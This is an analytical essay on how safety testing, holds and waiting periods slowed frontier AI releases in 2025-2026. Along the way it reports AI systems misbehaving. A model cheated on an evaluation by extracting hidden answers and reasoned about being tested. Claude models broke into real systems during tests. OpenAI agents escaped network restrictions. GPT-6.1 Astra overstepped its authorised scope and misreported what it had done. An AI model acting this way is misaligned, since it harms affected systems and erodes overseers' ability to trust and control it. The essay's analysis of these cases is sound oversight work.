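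In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some with only estimates of how long they take humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results under a title that adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. AI can run tests and read transcripts, but on this evidence it can't yet take over designing good tests. Tasks like this also need human graders each time METR tests a new model, so extra machines do little to speed up the evaluation.

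Faults in a benchmark matter more as models improve. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be broken. If broken tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect model scores 70%. When the best models solve only 20% of a benchmark, broken tasks are difficult to distinguish from hard ones and make little difference to the ranking. But when the maximum is 70%, a model that scores 66% could be failing only about one valid task in 17, and developers who took the score at face value would think it much weaker than it is. Somebody has to inspect the failures one at a time to find out which tasks are broken.

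Models can also exploit the test itself. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
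|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. More computing power would not have resolved the uncertainty, because it comes from how to interpret attempts METR had already recorded.

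The same model often reasoned about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a test that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be. METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, evaluators will have to find out whether those models have improved or have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

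One response is to make tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations from users who allow it, has the new model rewrite the final answer, and counts how often an automatic grader finds a violation. These tests run well in parallel, but detecting rare behaviour requires large samples. A developer needs about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. Past conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a different approach that uses longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

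### When a test can delay a release

A test delays a release only if its result can stop the release and the developer doesn't shorten the test to meet the release date. Two cases from early 2025 show the difference between tests that delay a release and tests that don't, because both involved about a week of testing.

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The release was only days away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Amodei gave the team the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's retelling of Bloomberg's account. Anthropic's policy at the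 time required stronger protections for a model above the capability threshold. If those protections weren't ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone it, so the tests could have stopped the release.

According to the Financial Times, o3's release date determined how long testers had. A person familiar with the testing said OpenAI wanted the model "out faster" because of demand. Evaluation took days because that was the time available, whether or not it needed more. So the length of a testing window alone doesn't show whether testing limits a developer's pace.

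The criticism of OpenAI comes from anonymous sources, and it doesn't show that longer tests would have found anything in o3. The story about Anthropic is flattering to the company and relies partly on Amodei's own description of the delay as painful. But Anthropic did accept a delay despite commercial pressure, which shows that a safety test can change a release date.

However, it changed one model's release date by only about a week and didn't change the pace of releases. Even if every Claude model had taken an extra week, the gaps between releases would have been the same, as long as testing didn't hold up work on the next model. Nor would the three-month biology trial necessarily limit a developer to four releases a year. A developer running three overlapping trials could release a model every month, though each model would be at least three months old on release, and the trials would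 need about 460 novices at any one time and a lot of laboratory space.

Evaluation limits the pace of releases when the people or facilities it needs can't handle enough models at once. Outside testers are closer to this point than developers, because several companies want the same few specialists. Segreto counted one flagship release every eight days across the seven developers in the first half of 2026. An outside organisation that spent two weeks on each would have to test almost two models at once, on average. METR doesn't test every model, and nobody requires every release to wait for its tests, so the shortage has mostly reduced the amount of outside testing rather than delaying releases.

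A bad result doesn't always cost time either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, internal tests had shown that it was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic launched it under stricter safeguards, as Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported. The company had begun strengthening its protections months before, in expectation of such a model. The delay from a failed test is roughly

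time to finish the safeguards − time left before the planned release

or zero if the safeguards will be ready first. A failure that calls for retraining takes longer to put right, and sometimes leads a developer to withhold a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers can also begin a release before they finish testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and continued testing until the general release on 9 July. It had limited the preview at the US government's request, so it is unclear how much of those 13 days the tests required. But the remaining tests were less of an obstacle to the launch because the partners already had the model.

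### When testing itself has to stop

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards because researchers wanted to measure what they could do, and that an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity evaluations for several weeks and announced on 31 August that it was resuming them under new controls.

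In this case, the test took longer to prepare because the models had become more capable. A sealed environment that can contain a weak model may not contain a stronger one, and engineers need time to check it before the first attempt. If a developer requires outside test results before release, suspending the tests delays every model that still needs them.

There is little sign that this happened at Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, one day after the announcement. A day is too short for a serious outside cybersecurity evaluation, so either the testers had done the work before the suspension, testing had restarted before the announcement, or Anthropic accepted other evidence. In the last case, outside evaluation could stop for a month without holding back releases.

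### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement includes company computers, office space and internal tools. Sam McCandlish noted in the statement published by ETV Bharat that these embedded evaluators are separate from METR's study of research speed, which began earlier.

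METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only organisation in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the middle tier may also publish freely, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

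This differs considerably from the usual terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's text. METR said the teams' review had not altered its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Embedded evaluators could also save time, because they don't have to negotiate access for each model and can follow it through training instead of starting two weeks before release. More of their work could then overlap with post-training, so a thorough assessment would delay the release less.

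Six people may not be enough to achieve this. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the six will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He compares them with the bank examiners Anthropic took as its example, who work in larger teams and follow decades of established procedure. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability. Without that growth, a faster developer would get less scrutiny per model.

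Earlier access matters most for models that only the company's staff can use. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is using it internally. Evaluators inside the company can examine such a model before it is first used in research. If Anthropic waited for their findings before using the model, that would be a feedback delay and could slow later models. METR has gained the right to examine models and publish its findings, but Anthropic still decides when its staff may start using a model and when to release it.

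## Models and training runs held back for safety work

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safer takes further work. A developer can hold back a training run, its own staff's use of a model, or a release until that work is complete. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in the second half of 2026.

Holding back a pretraining run delays every later model that needs the resulting base model, while a developer can hold back a finished model without necessarily delaying the next one.

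### Four kinds of safety work

Misuse safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help, such as a working plan for a cyberattack. The main tool is a classifier, a program that flags harmful requests and answers. The danger comes from people outside the company, so weak classifiers are a reason to delay the public release but needn't interrupt training or internal use.

Correcting a model's behaviour, usually called alignment, addresses harm that no user asked for. For example, a model might use a password it found by chance because that was the quickest way to finish a task. Filters are a poor remedy because each step may look harmless on its own. The developer has to change the model through more post-training and then repeat the tests. A badly behaved model also endangers the company's own systems, so such faults can delay internal use as well as release.

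Containment keeps a model from reaching outside computers while it is being trained or tested. In reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the model runs programs and uses tools many thousands of times, with nobody watching each attempt. If containment fails, the developer has to stop the run or accept the risk.

The fourth kind is protecting the model's weights, the parameters that training produces, from theft. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and the developer can't get the copy back.

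Securing model weights can delay the start of pretraining, even though an untrained network is not worth stealing. A developer could begin the run and finish the security work later, but rebuilding a cluster's network and access rules mid-run could interrupt training, and a thief may want the training methods as much as the weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models to protect both. Alignment work can also delay the start. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data to get better-behaved models, and changes to the data help most if they are made before the run.

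### Holds from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What the developer held | Stated reason | Length | What it released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Release of the first Claude | More safety testing | Until March 2023 | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Possible help with biological weapons | About a week | No new model |
| July 2025 | Release of OpenAI's gpt-oss | More safety tests | About three weeks | ChatGPT Agent |
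| April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at exploiting software flaws | About two months, until Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment | Safety concerns after an attack by its agents | Two weeks | No main model |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | No main model |
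| August 2026 | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning environments | Containment | Several weeks | No flagship; Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Containment | Partly over by 17 November | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came 50 days later | GPT-6.1 Sol |
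| Autumn 2026 | Full internal use of an Anthropic frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | Not stated | Unclear without a start date |
| November 2026 | General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Classifiers below standard | Open-ended | Fable 5.2 had come out on 9 November |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Weight security and alignment | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2, if the delay had begun by then |

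The earliest case shows that one developer's restraint may do little to slow the industry. Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people when it finished training the first Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei held the chatbot back for further testing and hoped to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told TIME he suspected it was the right choice, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

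Later cases also involved commercial pressure. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion when he delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to Infobae's Spanish-language *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would delay the launch of its open-weight model, planned for the following week, to run additional safety tests. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't add protections to copies that people have already downloaded, whereas it can still tighten the filters on a model it hosts itself. Altman had already postponed the model in June, citing an unexpected research result, so safety work accounted for only part of the total delay.

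### Staged access as a partial hold

Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026. In April the company gave the model to selected organisations only, and announced that it would not release it to the public because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

The public therefore waited more than three months for something that Anthropic's researchers could use throughout. Such a hold hardly slows the developer's own research, because it doesn't delay feedback, but it widens the gap between what the developer has and what its customers can buy. Amodei said that the decision to hold back Mythos had probably cost the company a large part of a lead of several months, according to an account of a Reuters report in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The hold hurt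 Anthropic's market position more than its research, because rivals had time to release comparable products.

Staged access has since become a regular part of Anthropic's releases. On 9 November 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 generally and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. By most ways of counting, that is an on-time release, but anyone outside those organisations who needs the withheld abilities is still waiting for them.

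Such an arrangement lets a developer earn money while its classifiers are unfinished and leaves it fewer people to monitor. If there are 200 approved organisations instead of 200 million users, staff can check each applicant and investigate each alarm. The protection depends on keeping everyone else out, and Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

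### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's training pauses came after its agents attacked another company during a test in July, a connection that NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* mentions in passing. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had announced it had stopped reinforcement learning for deployment on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

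GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after the longer hold ended and 56 days after GPT-5.6, a short gap for OpenAI. The pause lasted two weeks, a quarter of that gap, and without it Astra might have come out in August. But Astra's training may have been nearly complete when the pause began, in which case the pause would mostly have delayed its successors. The release dates don't show which happened, because OpenAI hadn't published a date for Astra that it then missed.

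The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its network access on 20 September. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would stop other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents from the summer. In either case, the fault was in containment, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

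That condition has no date, so the length of the pause is hard to establish. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 53 days after the announcement, so it must have allowed testing and tool use for at least that model by then. RogerDearnaley, commenting on a post about Anthropic's delay, put OpenAI's slowdown that autumn at around six weeks. He gave no source, but the figure fits within the 53 days. Parts of the pause could have ended much sooner, or could still apply to models that OpenAI hasn't released.

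Containment failures disrupt schedules because developers can't plan for them. A developer can start work on classifiers months before launch, but it learns of a leak in its training environment when a model finds it, during a run that is already occupying chips. The repair may also have to cover every run that uses the same environment, so one fault can halt work on several models at once.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

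OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the model after internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns.

The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions the user had permitted for a task, or reliably report what it had done. Each fault makes the other worse. If a model reports that it overstepped, the user can undo the damage and OpenAI can collect the case for training, but if the report leaves this out, the user may never find out.

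OpenAI described a trade-off with persistence, an agent's readiness to keep working on a task after something goes wrong. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful for long jobs, but a persistent agent also more often encounters situations where the permitted way to continue is blocked and an unpermitted way is available.

A made-up example shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose an agent oversteps at one obstacle in 1,000. In a short task with five obstacles, it will overstep about 0.5% of the time. In a long task with 100, the chance is

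1 − 0.999^100

or about 10%. The agent is no less careful at any single obstacle in the long task. It simply meets more of them.

OpenAI could train the agent to stop and ask for permission whenever it is in doubt. If it then stopped at 1% of obstacles, and these stops prevented nine out of ten oversteps, the chance of an overstep in the long task would fall to about 1%. But over 100 obstacles, the agent would stop at least once in about 63% of long tasks, and somebody would have to intervene. To do better, the agent would have to become more accurate about when to stop, which would take new training tasks and another round of tests, not just a filter added before launch.

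OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at about the same time, so the hold applied only to one model. Sol may have behaved better in the tests, or it may have been less able to cause harm when it misbehaved. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a stronger version could misbehave in the same way.

This is the clearest case so far of safety work lengthening the gap between a developer's main releases. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in between, and GPT-6.2 had still arrived on the same date, the two gaps would have averaged about 37 days. GPT-6.2's date might have changed, however, because staff who repaired one version could otherwise have worked on the next, and a successful GPT-6.1 might have left OpenAI in less of a hurry to replace it.

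Holding back GPT-6.1 probably slowed capability gains less than it reduced the number of releases. OpenAI could carry most of the improvements it had made for GPT-6.1 into GPT-6.2. Customers got one larger upgrade in November instead of two smaller ones.

### Three holds at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development enough for safety to keep up, but still rejected a full stop. The essay also described what Anthropic had held back, but news outlets disagreed about what was delayed. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, reported that Anthropic was delaying training by at least six weeks. CyberScoop, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), reported that the six-week delay applied to the model's public release.

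Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", according to a paragraph by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says the main reasons are alignment and the security of model weights, and denies that any incident, or credible suspicion of one, caused the delay. He adds that the delay will be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

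CyberScoop's mistake is understandable because the essay also describes two other holds, in a passage the article quotes. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Neither hold has a stated length. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the paused releases from the delayed training.

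The three will affect the pace at different times. The limit on internal use could have slowed research at once, because staff had less help from their best model. The hold on general releases may take longer to have a visible effect. Anthropic's last two gaps between Fable models were 84 and 69 days, so a similar gap would put the successor to Fable 5.2 between 17 January and 1 February 2027. If Anthropic improves its classifiers by then, the hold will not be visible in the Fable release dates, although launches of other models may still have slipped.

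The effect of the pretraining delay will appear last. If the run starts in January and lasts two to seven and a half months, and post-training and testing take another month, the new model will be ready between April and October 2027.

The six weeks could lengthen one gap between models or all of them, depending on what the time is used for. Anthropic can reuse a secure cluster for the next model, so that part of the work should delay the schedule only once. A higher standard of alignment applies to each generation, but staff can prepare the data and tests for one run during the previous run, so the standard will slow later models only if this preparation takes longer than the run.

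### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Freedom Bunker's article is hostile to Anthropic and collects most of the objections. One critic it quotes thinks the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Large training runs can start late for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries or a training recipe that isn't ready. Anthropic hadn't published a start date before it announced the delay, so outsiders can't compare the plan with the result. They also can't see whether the run begins in January.

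Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes offers a more specific alternative, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and may now need its chips for post-training. A break between pretraining runs would then be part of the normal cycle. METR's dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic finished its third unreleased model of the year in September or October. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fraud this public. That makes an invented delay somewhat less likely, but it does little to rule out an exaggerated one, because a run can be late for several reasons at once and the people involved may honestly disagree about which one mattered.

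Another complaint is that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. In its share prospectus of 26 October, the company said it had postponed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to guard against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Freedom Bunker treats this as the same delay, repackaged 11 days after the company went public.

The delay in the essay may well be the same one described in the prospectus, but the dates leave some doubt. If the delay in the essay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, the run was originally due to start on 20 November or later, almost a month after the prospectus. If the two delays are the same, the prospectus would have been describing a decision about a run that was not yet due. If the prospectus was describing an earlier delay that had already taken place, Anthropic has put off new base models by more than ten weeks in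 total. The stated reasons overlap, but the essay adds alignment.

The disclosure also helps Anthropic's case. Because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, the filing is better evidence than an essay that there was a delay and that security was a reason for it. Anthropic had also described the delay in writing a month before it could be used to support Amodei's proposals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes the accompanying warning that safety measures may slow the company's capability gains relative to its competitors. Such warnings are weaker evidence, because companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus.

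Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". Her answer is consistent with both essays, and releasing a finished model doesn't contradict delaying one that hasn't been started. But the prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping series of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. A company with several models in progress can delay one and still have something to sell, so a six-week delay hurts it less than it would hurt a company with a single model.

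In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and thinks it understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that it presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals. A six-week delay fits that reading because it is short enough to leave the plan intact.

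The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle much of this if they saw a dated training plan from October and a record of what had to be ready before the run could start. They could then report whether security work was the last item to finish. It is unclear whether they will see these documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that AI companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. The companies would probably want to protect training schedules too.

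### What six weeks is worth

Amodei argues that six weeks is not trivial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, six weeks is 46% of the lead over an American rival and between 12% and 23% of the lead over Chinese developers.

The lead over China may be smaller than he says. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index, according to Freedom Bunker. That was 62 days after Astra's release. A single index can overstate a model's abilities, and OpenAI had a more advanced model than Astra by then. But if the lead were only two months, losing six weeks would use up most of it.

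The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.6 points in six weeks. A 1.6-point gain is within the uncertainty of individual scores, but it is more than the one point by which Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro in June.

These figures assume that all work stops for six weeks, but research continues, and the run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six more weeks add about 13%. Anthropic may also have more chips by then. The model will be late but should be somewhat better than if training had started in November, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress. The same reasoning is used to estimate the longest training run worth starting, though Anthropic says it delayed this run for another reason.

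Investors showed no sign of expecting a heavy loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. One day's price reflects too many things to show that the delay had no financial cost, and shareholders may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents.

Amodei's figures are also relevant to how long a developer will hold back when its rivals don't. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's choice with an illustration in which the chance of a good outcome for humanity might be about 80% if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and 60% if another company does. Stopping altogether would then lower the chance of a good outcome. To apply the same numbers to a short delay, suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of developing advanced AI first, and the delay reduces this to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome falls from 70% to 69% unless the delay also makes Anthropic's own AI safer.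 To break even, the extra safety work has to raise the 80% to a little over 82%.

By this reasoning, a delay of a few weeks can be worthwhile and a delay of a year almost certainly isn't, since each further week gives up more of the lead and probably adds less safety. The weak point is the 20-point difference between the companies. Outsiders cannot measure it, and the head of any AI company could believe the same about his own. If they all believe it, each company will keep its delays short, even if they would all prefer that everyone took longer. Amodei draws a similar conclusion and asks for legislation that would bind his rivals too.

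OpenAI's and Anthropic's holds did not visibly slow Google, which rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Staff and computing power moved to safety

Staff who are moved to safety work may stay there after a delay ends. Mathur reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which make new models stronger and cheaper to run. More than 100 others are to follow, including some senior technical leaders.

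The size of the effect depends on how many capabilities researchers remain. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 leave. If research output is proportional to the square root of researchers multiplied by experiment compute, and compute stays the same, output falls by about 5%. Over a year, that is less than three weeks of lost progress, and after a little over two years the loss equals that of a six-week standstill. The loss could be larger if senior people leave, and smaller if AI takes over routine research.

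The move could also bring some releases forward, because when weak classifiers are holding up a launch, extra safeguards engineers may speed it up and extra capability researchers can't. Anthropic's decision is what one would expect if safety work had replaced research as the stage that limits its releases, at least its public ones.

The amount of computing power moved is less clear than the number of people moved. The restricted clusters are for training and running the most sensitive models, so they change where that work happens more than how the chips are used. They may still slow the work, because researchers who need special permission to use a system will probably run fewer quick trials on it. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

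Some of the security work is well suited to AI. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. The company is also using Claude to help replace outside suppliers' software with its own. Thousands of separate repairs can proceed in parallel, like the automated tests described earlier, and stronger models should complete them faster.

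Judging a new training method is harder to speed up. Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, both for safety and for how well people can still follow what the resulting model is doing. Somebody has to decide whether a gain in efficiency is worth having a model that is harder to supervise. If AI produces more advances to assess, the backlog of these decisions will grow unless the number of qualified staff grows too. Anthropic applies a similar check to the models themselves by requiring a new frontier model to wait 14 days before it helps with research on its successors.

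## Waiting periods and legal duties that slow development on purpose

Most of the holds in 2026 began with a fault or with safeguards that weren't ready. A waiting period applies even to a model that has passed all its tests, to give people time to find problems they don't yet know about.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for security and safety research once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' Japanese-language *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen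 the wait over time.

The rule delays feedback but doesn't change release dates. It wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling a model on the first day of the wait, although the company has usually kept its strongest models in-house for more than two weeks anyway.

Two weeks is long enough for one short evaluation, such as METR's preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but too short for another of METR's three-week attempts to get past Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents.

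The rule, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), counts the 14 days from the end of training and doesn't mention checkpoints. Researchers can work with checkpoints of a model while post-training continues, so they could have weeks of help from a nearly finished model before the wait begins.

The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply. Suppose the new model searches Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks for ones that a model could pass by cheating. Removing those tasks is safety work, because they teach models to cheat. It also makes the next model more capable, because that model will learn to solve problems instead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but doesn't provide for anyone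 to check that Anthropic observes the 14 days or to publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Such a log seems feasible, since the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls.

### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks models may soon be capable of. He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

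The largest possible effect is easy to calculate. Assume that a new generation takes 49 days of work, a spacing that METR's dates for Anthropic's three unreleased models allow. Assume also that work on each generation can't start until the developer may use the previous one, and that a wait of w days contributes nothing. The number of generations in a year is then

365 / (49 + w)

| Wait | Days per generation | Generations a year | Share of the pace without a wait |
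|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 7.4 | 100% |
| 14 days | 63 | 5.8 | 78% |
| 60 days | 109 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 90 days | 139 | 2.6 | 35% |

The same wait matters less when people do most of the research and each generation takes longer. If a generation took six months, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations by 7% and a 90-day wait by 33%. If AI did all the work instantly, a 14-day wait would still limit a developer to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to 6 and a 90-day wait to 4. This is why Amodei can call a fixed number of days a speed limit: it caps the number of generations per year however fast AI does the research.

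For 2026 the table greatly overstates the effect, because researchers keep working with the older model during the wait. By the earlier formula for feedback delays, a wait of w days delays the next model by only w × (1 − 1/r) days, if the new model would make researchers r times as fast. With an r of 1.25, a 14-day wait adds 2.8 days per generation and leaves 7.0 generations a year. A 60-day wait adds 12 days and leaves 6.0. With a 90-day wait, researchers would finish the next model in about 61 days using the older assistant, before the rule let them use the newer one. New models would keep coming, but researchers would always be working with an assistant at least one generation out of date.

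Even an r of 1.25 is probably too high for a single generation. METR's estimates imply that all the additional AI help at Anthropic since the earlier period multiplied the pace by about 1.6. Pretraining runs already under way, experiments and data collection also continue during a wait, whichever assistant the staff are using. The rule would delay development by nearly the full length of the wait only if r became large. With an r of 10, a 60-day wait would delay development by 54 days.

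Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and now thinks he should have written 85. The estimate with an r of 1.25 gives a similar reduction of about 5%, from 7.4 generations to 7.0. He also assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months if each counts in full.

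A legal wait would also need a definition of "much more capable", or a developer could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed the full wait. The agency would need a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily game, and existing measures rank models differently.

### Thresholds that are meant to stop a release

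By contrast, the leading developers' own policies require no delay until a model reaches a certain level of danger. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it as a promise to release a model with dangerous abilities only once matching safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such promises "if-then commitments". He admits that they are often vague and come with little justification, but thinks companies should adopt them early and improve them over time, as they do with products, because mature risk management could otherwise take decades to develop. He asks critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle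 the open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can revise a promise just before it becomes hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs to test for, before it had a model that needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need the third level, in May 2025, the policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed warning signs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

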